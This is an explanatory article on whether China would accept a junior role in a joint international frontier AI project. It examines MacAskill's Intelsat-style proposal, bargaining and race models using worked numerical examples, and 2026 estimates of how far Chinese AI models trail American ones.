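# Would China accept a junior role in a joint frontier AI project?

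## What a junior place in a joint AI project would mean

A joint frontier AI project is a single organisation, owned and overseen by several governments, that develops the most advanced artificial intelligence for them. No such organisation exists. Researchers have proposed several designs, which usually give the United States most of the votes because American companies lead the field. China is the main trailing power. Its best AI is behind America's, but it could continue developing AI alone. Under these designs, China would be a junior member, with fewer votes than the leading member, less control over the technology, or later access to it.

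A common aim of joint project designs is to give one developer a temporary monopoly, so that it can slow down or pause when a system looks dangerous without a rival overtaking it. If China declined to join and continued a large AI programme of its own, the developer would lose much of that freedom to slow down.

### The technology

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. To make one, a developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through a program and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, modify and further train the model, even without the developer's consent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing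 weights without their own government's help.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Chips are easier to count and withhold than ideas, so most plans for controlling AI start with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a plan for the US and China to lead a halt to dangerous AI research, sets its limits in FLOP and relies on tracking chips to check compliance.

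Most people who use a frontier model never hold its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers through an interface called an API, and the developer can raise the price, restrict the answers or cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download and run, and cannot take them back. Even without a model's weights, a developer can copy some of its ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies including OpenAI and Anthropic complain that Chinese developers do this to their models unfairly and at a fraction of the original cost, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

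### What makes a place junior

A "junior" role could mean anything from a slightly smaller vote to near-total dependence, so this section breaks it into five things a reader could look up in a treaty.

Votes are the most visible part of a junior role. How much power a member's share gives it depends on the voting rule. A state with 30% of the votes cannot block a decision by itself if a simple majority decides, but it comes close if decisions need two thirds, because just over a third of the votes is then enough to block.

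A member can have substantial voting power without physically controlling the weights or compute. If the data centres are on another state's territory and that state ignores a vote, the members who won the vote cannot shut down the machines or run the model themselves. Access to new models can also vary. All members might get a model on the same day, or some might wait months or get only a restricted version through an API while others work directly with the weights.

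The duty to stop training frontier models at home is probably the heaviest for a state like China. A small country with no frontier programme gives up nothing by promising not to run one, but China would give up its outside option, meaning what it expects to get by refusing the deal and continuing alone. How much of that it could recover depends on whether it has the right to leave and what it can take with it. A state that stopped training for five years and then left without the weights could be further behind than when it joined.

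### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete written proposal is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), by the philosopher Will MacAskill. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to continue. He expects many of its details to be wrong and has become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it. The note is still useful here because it includes percentages, voting rules and a draft treaty, while most proposals stay general.

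By MacAskill's demanding definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts can. His model for a joint project is Intelsat, the organisation through which the US and its allies built a global satellite communications network from 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines it at length. He borrows the idea of letting other countries influence a small number of important decisions while the US can "call the shots day to day", as Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) puts it. That makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to become bureaucratic.

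The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secret intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose firms are essential to making advanced chips, which gives these countries some bargaining power. MacAskill admits that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any international control. Large companies and other governments could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules.

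The invitation to later members explicitly includes China. China is not a founder because MacAskill presumes that the US would refuse. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance in chipmaking, to make Chinese membership more likely. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses in the World Trade Organization. China's membership would not be guaranteed, because the draft treaty lets members vote to exclude an applicant even if it is willing to pay and follow the rules.

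Equity determines votes. The US holds 52% and the eight other founders hold 15% together. Another 10% is for all countries in good standing, with half split equally among them and half divided by population. The remaining 23% is for sale to later members in stages, to help pay for successive training runs. Companies can buy some of this equity, but only countries can vote with it.

The US gets a majority of the votes to make the project feasible. It already dominates AI, and MacAskill argues that the most likely alternative to an international project is one that the US dominates anyway. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the US has by itself, so they can be made quickly. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These include which values and limits to build into the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and which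 countries count as in good standing. The higher threshold is meant to constrain the US where the stakes are greatest.

A later member would have less influence than it might seem, because the founders' combined 67% just clears two thirds and they need no other votes if they agree. The draft treaty in the appendix requires two thirds of the votes but, unlike the main text, does not require the founders' separate consent. This would help a large later member, because the US could get the votes it lacked from that member instead of from the other founders.

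**Weights and compute.** Half of the project's data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries. MacAskill proposes the American half partly as an incentive for Washington and partly because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without two thirds of the founders. One way to do this is secret sharing, in which a set number of key-holders must combine their pieces before any of them can read the file.

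Both devices guard against the danger that the US might seize the data centres once AGI exists. He suspects that the US might not accept the kill switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. Later members don't get a switch or a piece of the key in either version. China would have more reason than Canada or Japan to fear an American seizure, but none of the protections that the plan offers them.

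**Training at home.** Members agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the project approves and can verify that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. The project may change the threshold as the technology develops. The draft treaty does not list setting the threshold as a major decision, so on a literal reading the US could change the limit on Chinese training by its own vote.

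The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants the project to have a decisive lead so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. That lead would also put a country that refused to join at a greater disadvantage.

**Leaving.** The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Its terms are interim, and the members must replace them with permanent ones within five years of the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. A junior member could hope for better terms then. But the new negotiation might begin only after AGI exists, when the US could be far stronger. Forethought concedes in the earlier paper on Intelsat that the US may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing.

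### Joining, abstaining or refusing

China could choose among three positions under this plan, because a country can also stay outside the project in good standing. To do so, it must verifiably stay below the training threshold, unless it has permission to exceed it, and must not commit cyberattacks or other aggression against members. The table compares the three positions with a founder's, under Forethought's terms.

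| | Founder | Later member | Non-member in good standing | Non-member not in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | US 52%, the other eight 15% together | In proportion to equity bought | None | None |
| Weights and compute | Part of the encrypted weights, data centres, kill switches | Right to buy frontier chips | No right to buy frontier chips | No AI-related trade |
| Use of the models | At least the API access open to non-members | At least the API access open to non-members | Cheap, restricted API access | None |
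| Profits | In proportion to investment | In proportion to investment | A portion of the 10% reserve | None |
| Large training runs at home | Only with approval | Only with approval | Only with permission | No limit under the treaty |

Countries in good standing would also get a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. MacAskill wants outsiders to gain from the arrangement so that they have less reason to steal weights or race. China has about a sixth of the world's population, so if every country qualified, its portion of the reserve would be modest, at a little under 1% of the equity.

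The penalty for refusing is heavier. China would lose AI-related trade, and the project might also get chip suppliers to promise not to sell to countries out of favour. Forethought names China and Russia as possible examples. Good standing and membership both require China to stop its largest training runs, so membership mainly adds chips, a larger financial stake and a minority vote.

MacAskill argues that other countries would join because, if the US builds AGI alone, they lose any control over it and risk total disempowerment. This argument is persuasive for New Zealand but weaker for China, which has its own AI programme and would compare the offer with what that programme might achieve.

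### No government has made the offer

No government has offered China any role in a joint project. Washington and Beijing have agreed to much smaller steps. In September 2026 they set up a regular exchange on AI, which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported under its American name, the Super Intelligence Dialogue. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The plans for the dialogue included sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching statements from them.

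When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced this while insisting that American laboratories must keep their lead. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

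The nearest thing to an invitation came from OpenAI, whose head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in May 2026 that the company would support a US-led governance body with China as a member. He compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, so it would set safety standards, not build AI. Claims Journal noted that White House officials had already signalled opposition to worldwide governance. American policy advice also mostly discourages sharing AI technology with China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also wants the US to ensure that its technology does not aid Chinese AI development.

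All the evidence on how China would answer is therefore indirect. It comes in six kinds:

- Bargaining theory, which gives the conditions under which a weaker side does better by accepting an unequal deal.
- Measurements of how far China trails and of its means of catching up, which indicate how good its outside option is.
- Chinese statements and conduct, including China's past choices when other states offered it a lesser role.
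- Historical cases in which other trailing powers faced similar offers.
- Experiments, surveys and simulation games on how people respond to unequal terms, although hardly any of the participants govern a country.
- Calculations of what a given share of votes, or a guarantee such as holding part of the weights, would be worth to the member that has it.

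## What bargaining theory says about when the weaker side accepts

A state joins a voluntary agreement only if it expects to do better by joining than by staying out. Economists call this the participation condition. A trailing power may therefore accept very unequal terms if its prospects are poor, but reject much fairer ones if it expects to catch up.

The standard model comes from research on war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, described two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon argued that because fighting is wasteful, there is nearly always a peaceful bargain that both sides would prefer, and he sought to explain why states sometimes fail to reach it.

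### The room for a deal

An AI race wastes something too if it can end in a disaster that harms both sides. Consider a race between two states, a leader and a laggard, as researchers usually call the state that is ahead and the state that is behind. Winning is worth 100 points, losing is worth 10, and a disaster leaves both with 0. The race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. If it doesn't, the laggard has a 30% chance of winning. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Going alone is then worth:

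- to the laggard, 0.8 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10) = 29.6
- to the leader, 0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10) = 58.4

The laggard needs at least 29.6 and the leader at least 58.4, for a total of 88. Suppose a joint project would avoid the disaster and be worth 100. The two states then have 12 extra points to divide, so the laggard's share has to be between 29.6 and 41.6. Every share in that range is a junior one. If both sides trust the deal, a rational laggard accepts about a third of the total.

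This is a share of the project's total value to its members, including income, security and influence over how they use the technology, not a share of the votes.

All the room for a deal comes from avoiding the disaster. If the race had only a 10% chance of ending in disaster, that room would shrink from 12 points to 1. Below about 9%, the two states together would expect more from racing than from the project, and no division could satisfy both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that the overall incentives favour international cooperation if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. The example supports this for governments that think the risk is large, but a government that puts the risk at 5% would have no reason to join on these numbers.

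The project also has to be safer than the race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) warns that cooperation between developers can increase total expected damage if it speeds up development and nobody charges them for the added risk. In the example, a joint project with a 10% chance of disaster would be worth 90, which leaves 2 points to divide, and a 12% chance would leave none. The safety of Forethought's project would therefore depend on whether it used its lead to slow down.

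A leader can also get agreement by making refusal worse. If the trade ban in Forethought's plan cut the laggard's chance of winning from 30% to 20%, going alone would be worth only 22.4 to the laggard, and it would accept a smaller share. But joining would also have to be better for the laggard than staying outside in good standing.

### Promises the leader could break

So far the laggard has assumed that the leader will deliver what it promised. A commitment problem arises when one side will later have the power and the motive to break its promise, and nobody can stop it. Fearon showed that this problem can cause war even between states that know each other's strength and intentions perfectly.

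Fearon's main case is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. He argued that the declining state mostly fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and may attack even if it doesn't expect its rival to. Similarly, a laggard could refuse a joint project because it fears the terms it would get in a renegotiation after AGI exists, even if it never expects the leader to attack it with AI.

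The problem is worse when the thing conceded is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides would have preferred to avoid. A laggard that stops its frontier training makes this kind of concession, because stopping weakens it in every later negotiation.

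The example can include this danger. Let q be the probability that the leader breaks the deal, and suppose that the laggard then keeps only 5 points, having closed its own programme. Membership with a promised share s is worth (1 − q) × s + q × 5, and the laggard joins only if this is at least 29.6. The smallest share it can accept is therefore:

s = (29.6 − 5q) / (1 − q)

With q at 0.1, the laggard needs a share of 32.3. At 0.3 it needs 40.1, close to 41.6, the most a leader would offer if it meant to keep its word. The required share passes that limit when q is about 0.33. When q is about 0.45, the required share passes 50, so no junior share is enough. Moderate distrust can therefore prevent a deal that would benefit both states.

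A leader that planned to break the deal could promise the laggard almost anything, since it wouldn't expect to keep its promises. The laggard therefore has little reason to treat a generous offer as proof of good faith unless the leader also gives up something it can't take back.

According to Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), bargaining breaks down if nobody can enforce promises and power will shift by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount the two sides save by agreeing. The surplus in the example is 12 points. If the laggard closes its programme and the leader can then take 95, compared with the 58.4 it expects from a race, the shift is 36.6 points. That is about three times the surplus, so the laggard should refuse. This is only a rough application of Powell's model, which divides benefits over many periods.

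By the same reasoning, several changes could repair the deal. One is for the leader to hand over most of the laggard's share early. The laggard can count on keeping only 5 points after the shift, so it would need the other 24.6 before then, perhaps as money, chips or technology that the leader can't take back.

The leader could also hand over some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon pointed to the European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. The equivalent in a joint project would be a guarantee, such as compute on the laggard's territory. If a guarantee let a betrayed laggard keep 20 points instead of 5, the share it needs when q is 0.3 would fall from 40.1 to 33.7.

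The weaker side is also more likely to accept if power shifts slowly. Powell discusses an earlier result of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that affects their military strength. As long as each concession changes the balance only slightly, they never fight, because the weaker state always does at least as well by conceding a little more. This supports closing a laggard's programme in stages. But the result fails if power can jump suddenly, as many people expect it to with AGI.

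The size of q depends partly on how fast others would notice a violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models when a state would abandon an AI agreement. The model compares the value of cooperating, set at 1, with the value of defecting, which depends on the value of winning a race, the chance of catastrophe, and the chance that the first state to defect would win. With rapid detection, that last chance might be close to 50%. Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing and catastrophe has a 20% chance. Defecting is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, less than cooperating. If slow detection gives the defector a 70% chance of winning, defecting is worth 1.12 and the agreement is in danger. A leader starts with an advantage, so its chance of winning could be above 50% even with fast detection.

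Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, criticised this account of war because it doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The same question applies to refusing a joint project, since a laggard that keeps racing and loses will depend on the winner's restraint too, and without a treaty. The 10 points for losing assume that the winner leaves it something. If a race loser could expect only 5 points, the same as a betrayed member, going alone would be worth 26.8 instead of 29.6, and joining would look a little better.

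### The chance of catching up

In the example, the laggard's chance of winning affects the minimum it would accept more than anything else does. Each extra percentage point raises the value of going alone by 0.72 points. The table repeats the calculation for three different chances of winning. Its last column gives the highest probability of betrayal at which a leader that meant to keep its word would still offer enough for the laggard to accept.

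| Laggard's chance of winning | Going alone, laggard | Going alone, leader | Shares both accept with full trust | Share the laggard needs if q = 0.3 | Highest q for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2 | 72.8 | 15.2 to 27.2 | 19.6 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 29.6 | 58.4 | 29.6 to 41.6 | 40.1 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 to 56.0 | 60.7 | 0.24 |

A weak laggard will accept a small share even if it strongly distrusts the leader, because it has little to lose. A laggard with an even chance of winning needs almost half the value even if it trusts the leader completely. With a 30% chance of betrayal, it needs 60.7% of the value, which would make it the senior partner. China's actual odds depend on chips, distillation and other means of catching up, which later sections examine.

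These figures also show why a laggard might wait. Suppose its chance is 30% today, but it expects new chip factories to raise this to 50% within two years. It could then ask for at least 44, which is more than the 41.6 the leader would offer at most today. Accepting the 41.6 would be the better choice only if the risk of a disaster during those two years were above about 5%. The leader could promise a share that grows over time, but it might break that promise too.

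Strictly, a forecast of who will win should already include the factories the laggard expects to build. The two states may then have different forecasts. If the laggard thinks it has a 50% chance and the leader thinks the laggard has 30%, the laggard asks for 44 and the leader offers no more than 41.6. In the example, a deal becomes impossible once the laggard's estimate is about 17 percentage points higher than the leader's.

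The two sides can't easily settle how strong the laggard is by talking, because a laggard has a reason to exaggerate its strength whatever the truth is. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Japan's forces were better than most Russians thought, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and revealing Japan's war plans would have made them less likely to work. A laggard with a secret advance in chips or algorithms would have the same difficulty, and might prefer to wait until it has models that demonstrate the advance.

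Waiting can be sensible even if the laggard has no idea whether its position will improve. Suppose the leader offers 35 and leaves the offer open, while the laggard's chance will turn out to be either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. If it turns out to be 10%, the laggard can take the 35, and if it turns out to be 50%, it can go alone for 44. Waiting therefore gets it 39.5 on average, minus whatever it loses to the risk of disaster in the meantime, compared with 35 for accepting at once. A deadline would remove this advantage only if the laggard believed the leader wouldn't repeat the offer later.

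### What the race models add

In the example, the risk of disaster is 20% whatever the two states do. In practice the risk depends on how hard they compete, and several formal models describe that relationship.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team has a random level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score for capability minus safety builds AI first, and its level of safety is also its chance of avoiding disaster. The model's measure of enmity runs from 0, when a team is indifferent to a rival's success, to 1, when it considers that success as bad as a disaster. When two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and capability and safety count equally, enmity of 1 leads each team to give up half its safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity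 falls to 0.5, both choose full safety.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, two teams at enmity 1 each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If they can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because the leading team takes more risk when its rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams into joint projects, which would reduce both enmity and the number of competitors. But no team in the model receives an offer, so the model can't be used to predict which terms a weaker team would accept.

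*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that the greatest danger may come from the laggard in a technology race. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time and choose between using a technology early and waiting until they understand it better. A laggard has little to gain from early use when it is far behind, but much more when it is fairly capable and badly wants to stop its rival from winning. If it then draws level, it becomes more careful.

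A reckless laggard lowers the value of racing for both states. With a 40% risk of disaster and the same 30% chance of winning, racing is worth 22.2 to the laggard and 43.8 to the leader. The laggard would accept less than before, but the leader would now concede up to 56.2 to avoid the race. A laggard may therefore get a better offer by seeming willing to take risks.

#### The gap between the two sides

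*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper about trading technology for restraint, contains the model closest to China's decision. The model is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear power. In the model, two states build up AI knowledge through research that sometimes succeeds and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. At an unknown point, one more discovery produces "transformative AI", which brings lasting benefit to the state that made the discovery and lasting harm to the other.

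Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research again, both return to racing. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research or causing accidents of its own. It also accepts a very junior position, in which the leader will reach transformative AI first and won't share it.

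Whether the two sides agree depends on how far behind the laggard is. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up racing, with or without a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If those benefits are larger, the laggard always races if there is no deal, and what they call the Goldilocks effect can appear. In their illustration, both states cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When it is only one behind, the laggard prefers to race because it might win, and when it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race because it has too little to fear.

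The worked example gives a similar result if the risk of disaster falls as the gap grows. Suppose a distant laggard has a 10% chance of winning and the race has only a 5% chance of disaster. The leader then expects 86.5 from going alone, so it would give up at most 13.5, while the laggard wants at least 18. China could therefore be willing to accept a junior role that the US has no reason to offer.

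Stafford and Trager also explain why money may not work. If the leader pays the laggard a little each year, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard expects this and refuses at the start. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and continue racing. Sharing technology works better because the laggard remains able to race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep the deal. Restricted API access wouldn't preserve that ability, since the leader could switch it off and the laggard would have learned little about building such models.

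The Goldilocks result holds only if each discovery has a low chance of being the decisive one, because the laggard gives up the main prize for smaller benefits along the way and needs enough time to enjoy them. A government that thinks AGI is one or two breakthroughs away can't rely on this result.

#### Restraint without a joint project

A laggard might also hope that both sides will slow down without either becoming a junior member. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse when two rivals would hold back without any outside authority. They model companies but think the results might also apply to the US and China.

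Each company in the model chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both are in danger whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, restraint can last, and it no longer makes sense for both to race forever. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

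In the outcome with restraint, the leading company waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance at the pace of safety research. A follower that expects this restraint has a much better outside option than racing, perhaps worth as much as half of the total value, and would reject any junior share. But the leader waits only if the danger is high enough and it believes that the follower will slow down after catching up. In one example, a leader facing a rival that never slows down chooses to race at once because racing yields 0.3448 and a temporary pause yields 0.3396, a difference of under 2%.

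Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between building a model and releasing it, when the rival can't see it. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short, because a long one lets a cheater build a larger lead before the other side reacts. A junior member would face the same problem if it could see only the models the project released. It would need access to internal models to know whether the leader was keeping its word.

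### Gains compared with the rival's

The participation condition assumes that a state cares only about its own gains. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others. A state might refuse a profitable deal if its rival would profit more, since the rival could later use that advantage against it.

We can include this by subtracting k points from each state's payoff for every point its rival gets. When k is 0.5, the range of shares that both states accept shrinks from 12 points to 4, between 33.6 and 37.6. When k is 1, each state cares only about the difference between the two payoffs, and the range shrinks to a single point at 35.6, where both are indifferent between joining and racing.

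But a k of 0.5 implies that the laggard would prefer a disaster that leaves both states with 0 to losing the race. Losing is worth 10 to the laggard, minus half of the winner's 100, which makes −40. On these numbers, any k above 0.1 implies the same preference. At exactly 0.1, the range is still almost 10 points wide, from 30.7 to 40.5. Concern for relative gains therefore doesn't rule out a deal by itself, unless a state would rather share a disaster than see its rival win. It is more harmful in combination with distrust, which can eliminate the rest of the range.

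In a 1991 reply to Grieco, Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter most when only two states are involved and much less when there are many, because a loss to one rival may come with gains on others. His argument applies less here because the US and China each treat the other as their main rival in AI. Robert Powell, also replying in 1991, argued that states can behave as Grieco described without caring about rank for its own sake, because they worry about a rival's gains when the rival could turn them into a military advantage without unacceptable losses. On Powell's view, concern about relative gains is largely another form of the commitment problem, and a guarantee that the leader can't use the project's AI against members would reduce both.

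Repeated dealings usually help rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon, citing Powell's 1991 article, explains that this fails when one betrayal can permanently eliminate a state, because that state cannot punish the betrayer afterward. The total disempowerment MacAskill warns of is a danger of this kind.

### Bargaining after joining

A state's outside option still matters after it joins an institution. In Erik Voeten's 2001 model of the UN Security Council, five permanent members can veto a decision, but if a superpower can credibly act without the Council, the others may approve something they dislike to avoid being left out. Their vetoes therefore give them less influence than the rules suggest. Similarly, if the US could leave a joint project and continue alone with its own data centres, the other members would have to consider that before blocking a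 decision.

Phillip Lipscy compared the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with the World Bank to explain why some institutions adapt to changes in power faster than others. Countries can get development loans from many lenders, so a dissatisfied member of the World Bank can threaten to go elsewhere. The IMF has fewer substitutes as an emergency lender, and rising countries have found it harder to gain influence there. A joint AI project is meant to have no substitutes. A junior member that had closed its own frontier programme would have little leverage if it later wanted more votes, so its first terms might last a long time. The weaker side therefore has another reason to bargain hard before it joins, or to insist on keeping some capacity of its own.

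### Where the theory is weakest

**A deal that benefits a country can still harm the people who have to approve it.** Powell modelled a government that has to share its country's resources with a rival faction at home. If fighting and winning abroad gives the government a better chance of staying in power than settling does, it may choose to fight, even though settling would leave the country richer. Suppose China's leadership would have a 95% chance of keeping power if it refused a joint project and an 80% chance if it accepted a junior role. If it values outcomes only while it is in power, going alone is worth 0.95 × 29.6 = 28.1 and a share of 35 is worth 0.8 × 35 = 28. The leadership would therefore refuse, even though the country would get 35 from the deal and only 29.6 alone. The same problem applies in Washington, where a president would have to defend giving China a third of the value.

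**These values are guesses, and changing them can reverse the answer.** If losing the race is worth 30 instead of 10, perhaps because the loser can soon copy the winner's technology, the two states together expect 104 from racing, so no deal can make both better off. Caution, by contrast, makes the laggard willing to accept less. Economists often model a cautious decision-maker by taking the square root of each outcome before averaging, which gives less weight to big wins. A cautious laggard would then accept 17.4 points for certain instead of racing, far below the original 29.6. But it would also fear betrayal more, so guarantees would matter more.

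Even correct values wouldn't allow a confident prediction. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining any single war is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. Bargaining theory can identify terms that China would have strong reasons to refuse, but it is much less useful for predicting how China would respond to an offer inside the acceptable range.

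**Rank may matter for its own sake.** Theories of status suggest that a government might dislike being a junior partner to the US even if it lost nothing else by it. If junior rank lowers the laggard's payoff by 15 points and losing a race carries no such penalty, the laggard needs a share of at least 44.6 to join, which is more than the leader would give. But losing would probably be humiliating too. If losing carries the same 15-point penalty, going alone becomes less attractive and the share the laggard needs falls to 36.2, which the leader would still accept.

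## Measurements of how far China trails

The capability lag is the time between a US model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 put it at four to eight months for models that the public can use. Some commentators put it at a few weeks, while others expect the lag to grow because US companies now use AI to speed up their research.

### Turning test scores into months

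Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a statistical method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can place models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

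Such figures come from comparing individual models' scores and release dates. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored about 152 on the index. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scored about 153. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The highest-scoring open-weight models in that comparison are Chinese, though it isn't strictly a comparison between countries.

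The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a longer lag. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI treats each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the test results, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

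The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI also found small gaps on several well-known public tests, such as 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on a set of difficult science questions. The gaps were much larger on two tests whose tasks aren't public. V4 Pro scored 44% against 78% on CAISI's test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, and 46% against 79% on the ARC Prize Foundation's abstract reasoning puzzles.

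One explanation is that developers tune their models to famous tests, or that the questions leak into the training data. Another is that the private tests are harder, which leaves more room for a gap to show. V4 Pro also did badly on hacking challenges that CAISI drew from a university's public platform, scoring 32% against 71%, so the secrecy of the tests probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

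CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the high end of the 2026 estimates, and its method is open to criticism. V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, so most of the lag comes from the other three. CAISI developed two of those itself and hadn't yet described the programming one in detail, so outsiders can't easily check it. The hacking test was the only cybersecurity benchmark of the nine, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the tasks.

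The formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, while Epoch's index estimates this for each benchmark. CAISI ran all the models with the same software for carrying out long tasks and the same limits on computation, which makes the comparison even but might not show each model's best performance. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts China's access to chips and so has a stake in whether those restrictions appear to work.

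In CAISI's favour, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model correctly. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a lag of months, though a somewhat shorter one. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Chinese open-weight models with the best closed models at hacking. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old American model on short tasks and one almost seven months old on long simulated attacks. The gap had narrowed from the six to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI thought its setup slightly underrated open-weight models and warned against applying the result to other abilities.

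### How a 3% gap can be several months

Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, suggests that the two countries are nearly level. Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that the best American model scored 1,503 in March and led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. The scores are ratings from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

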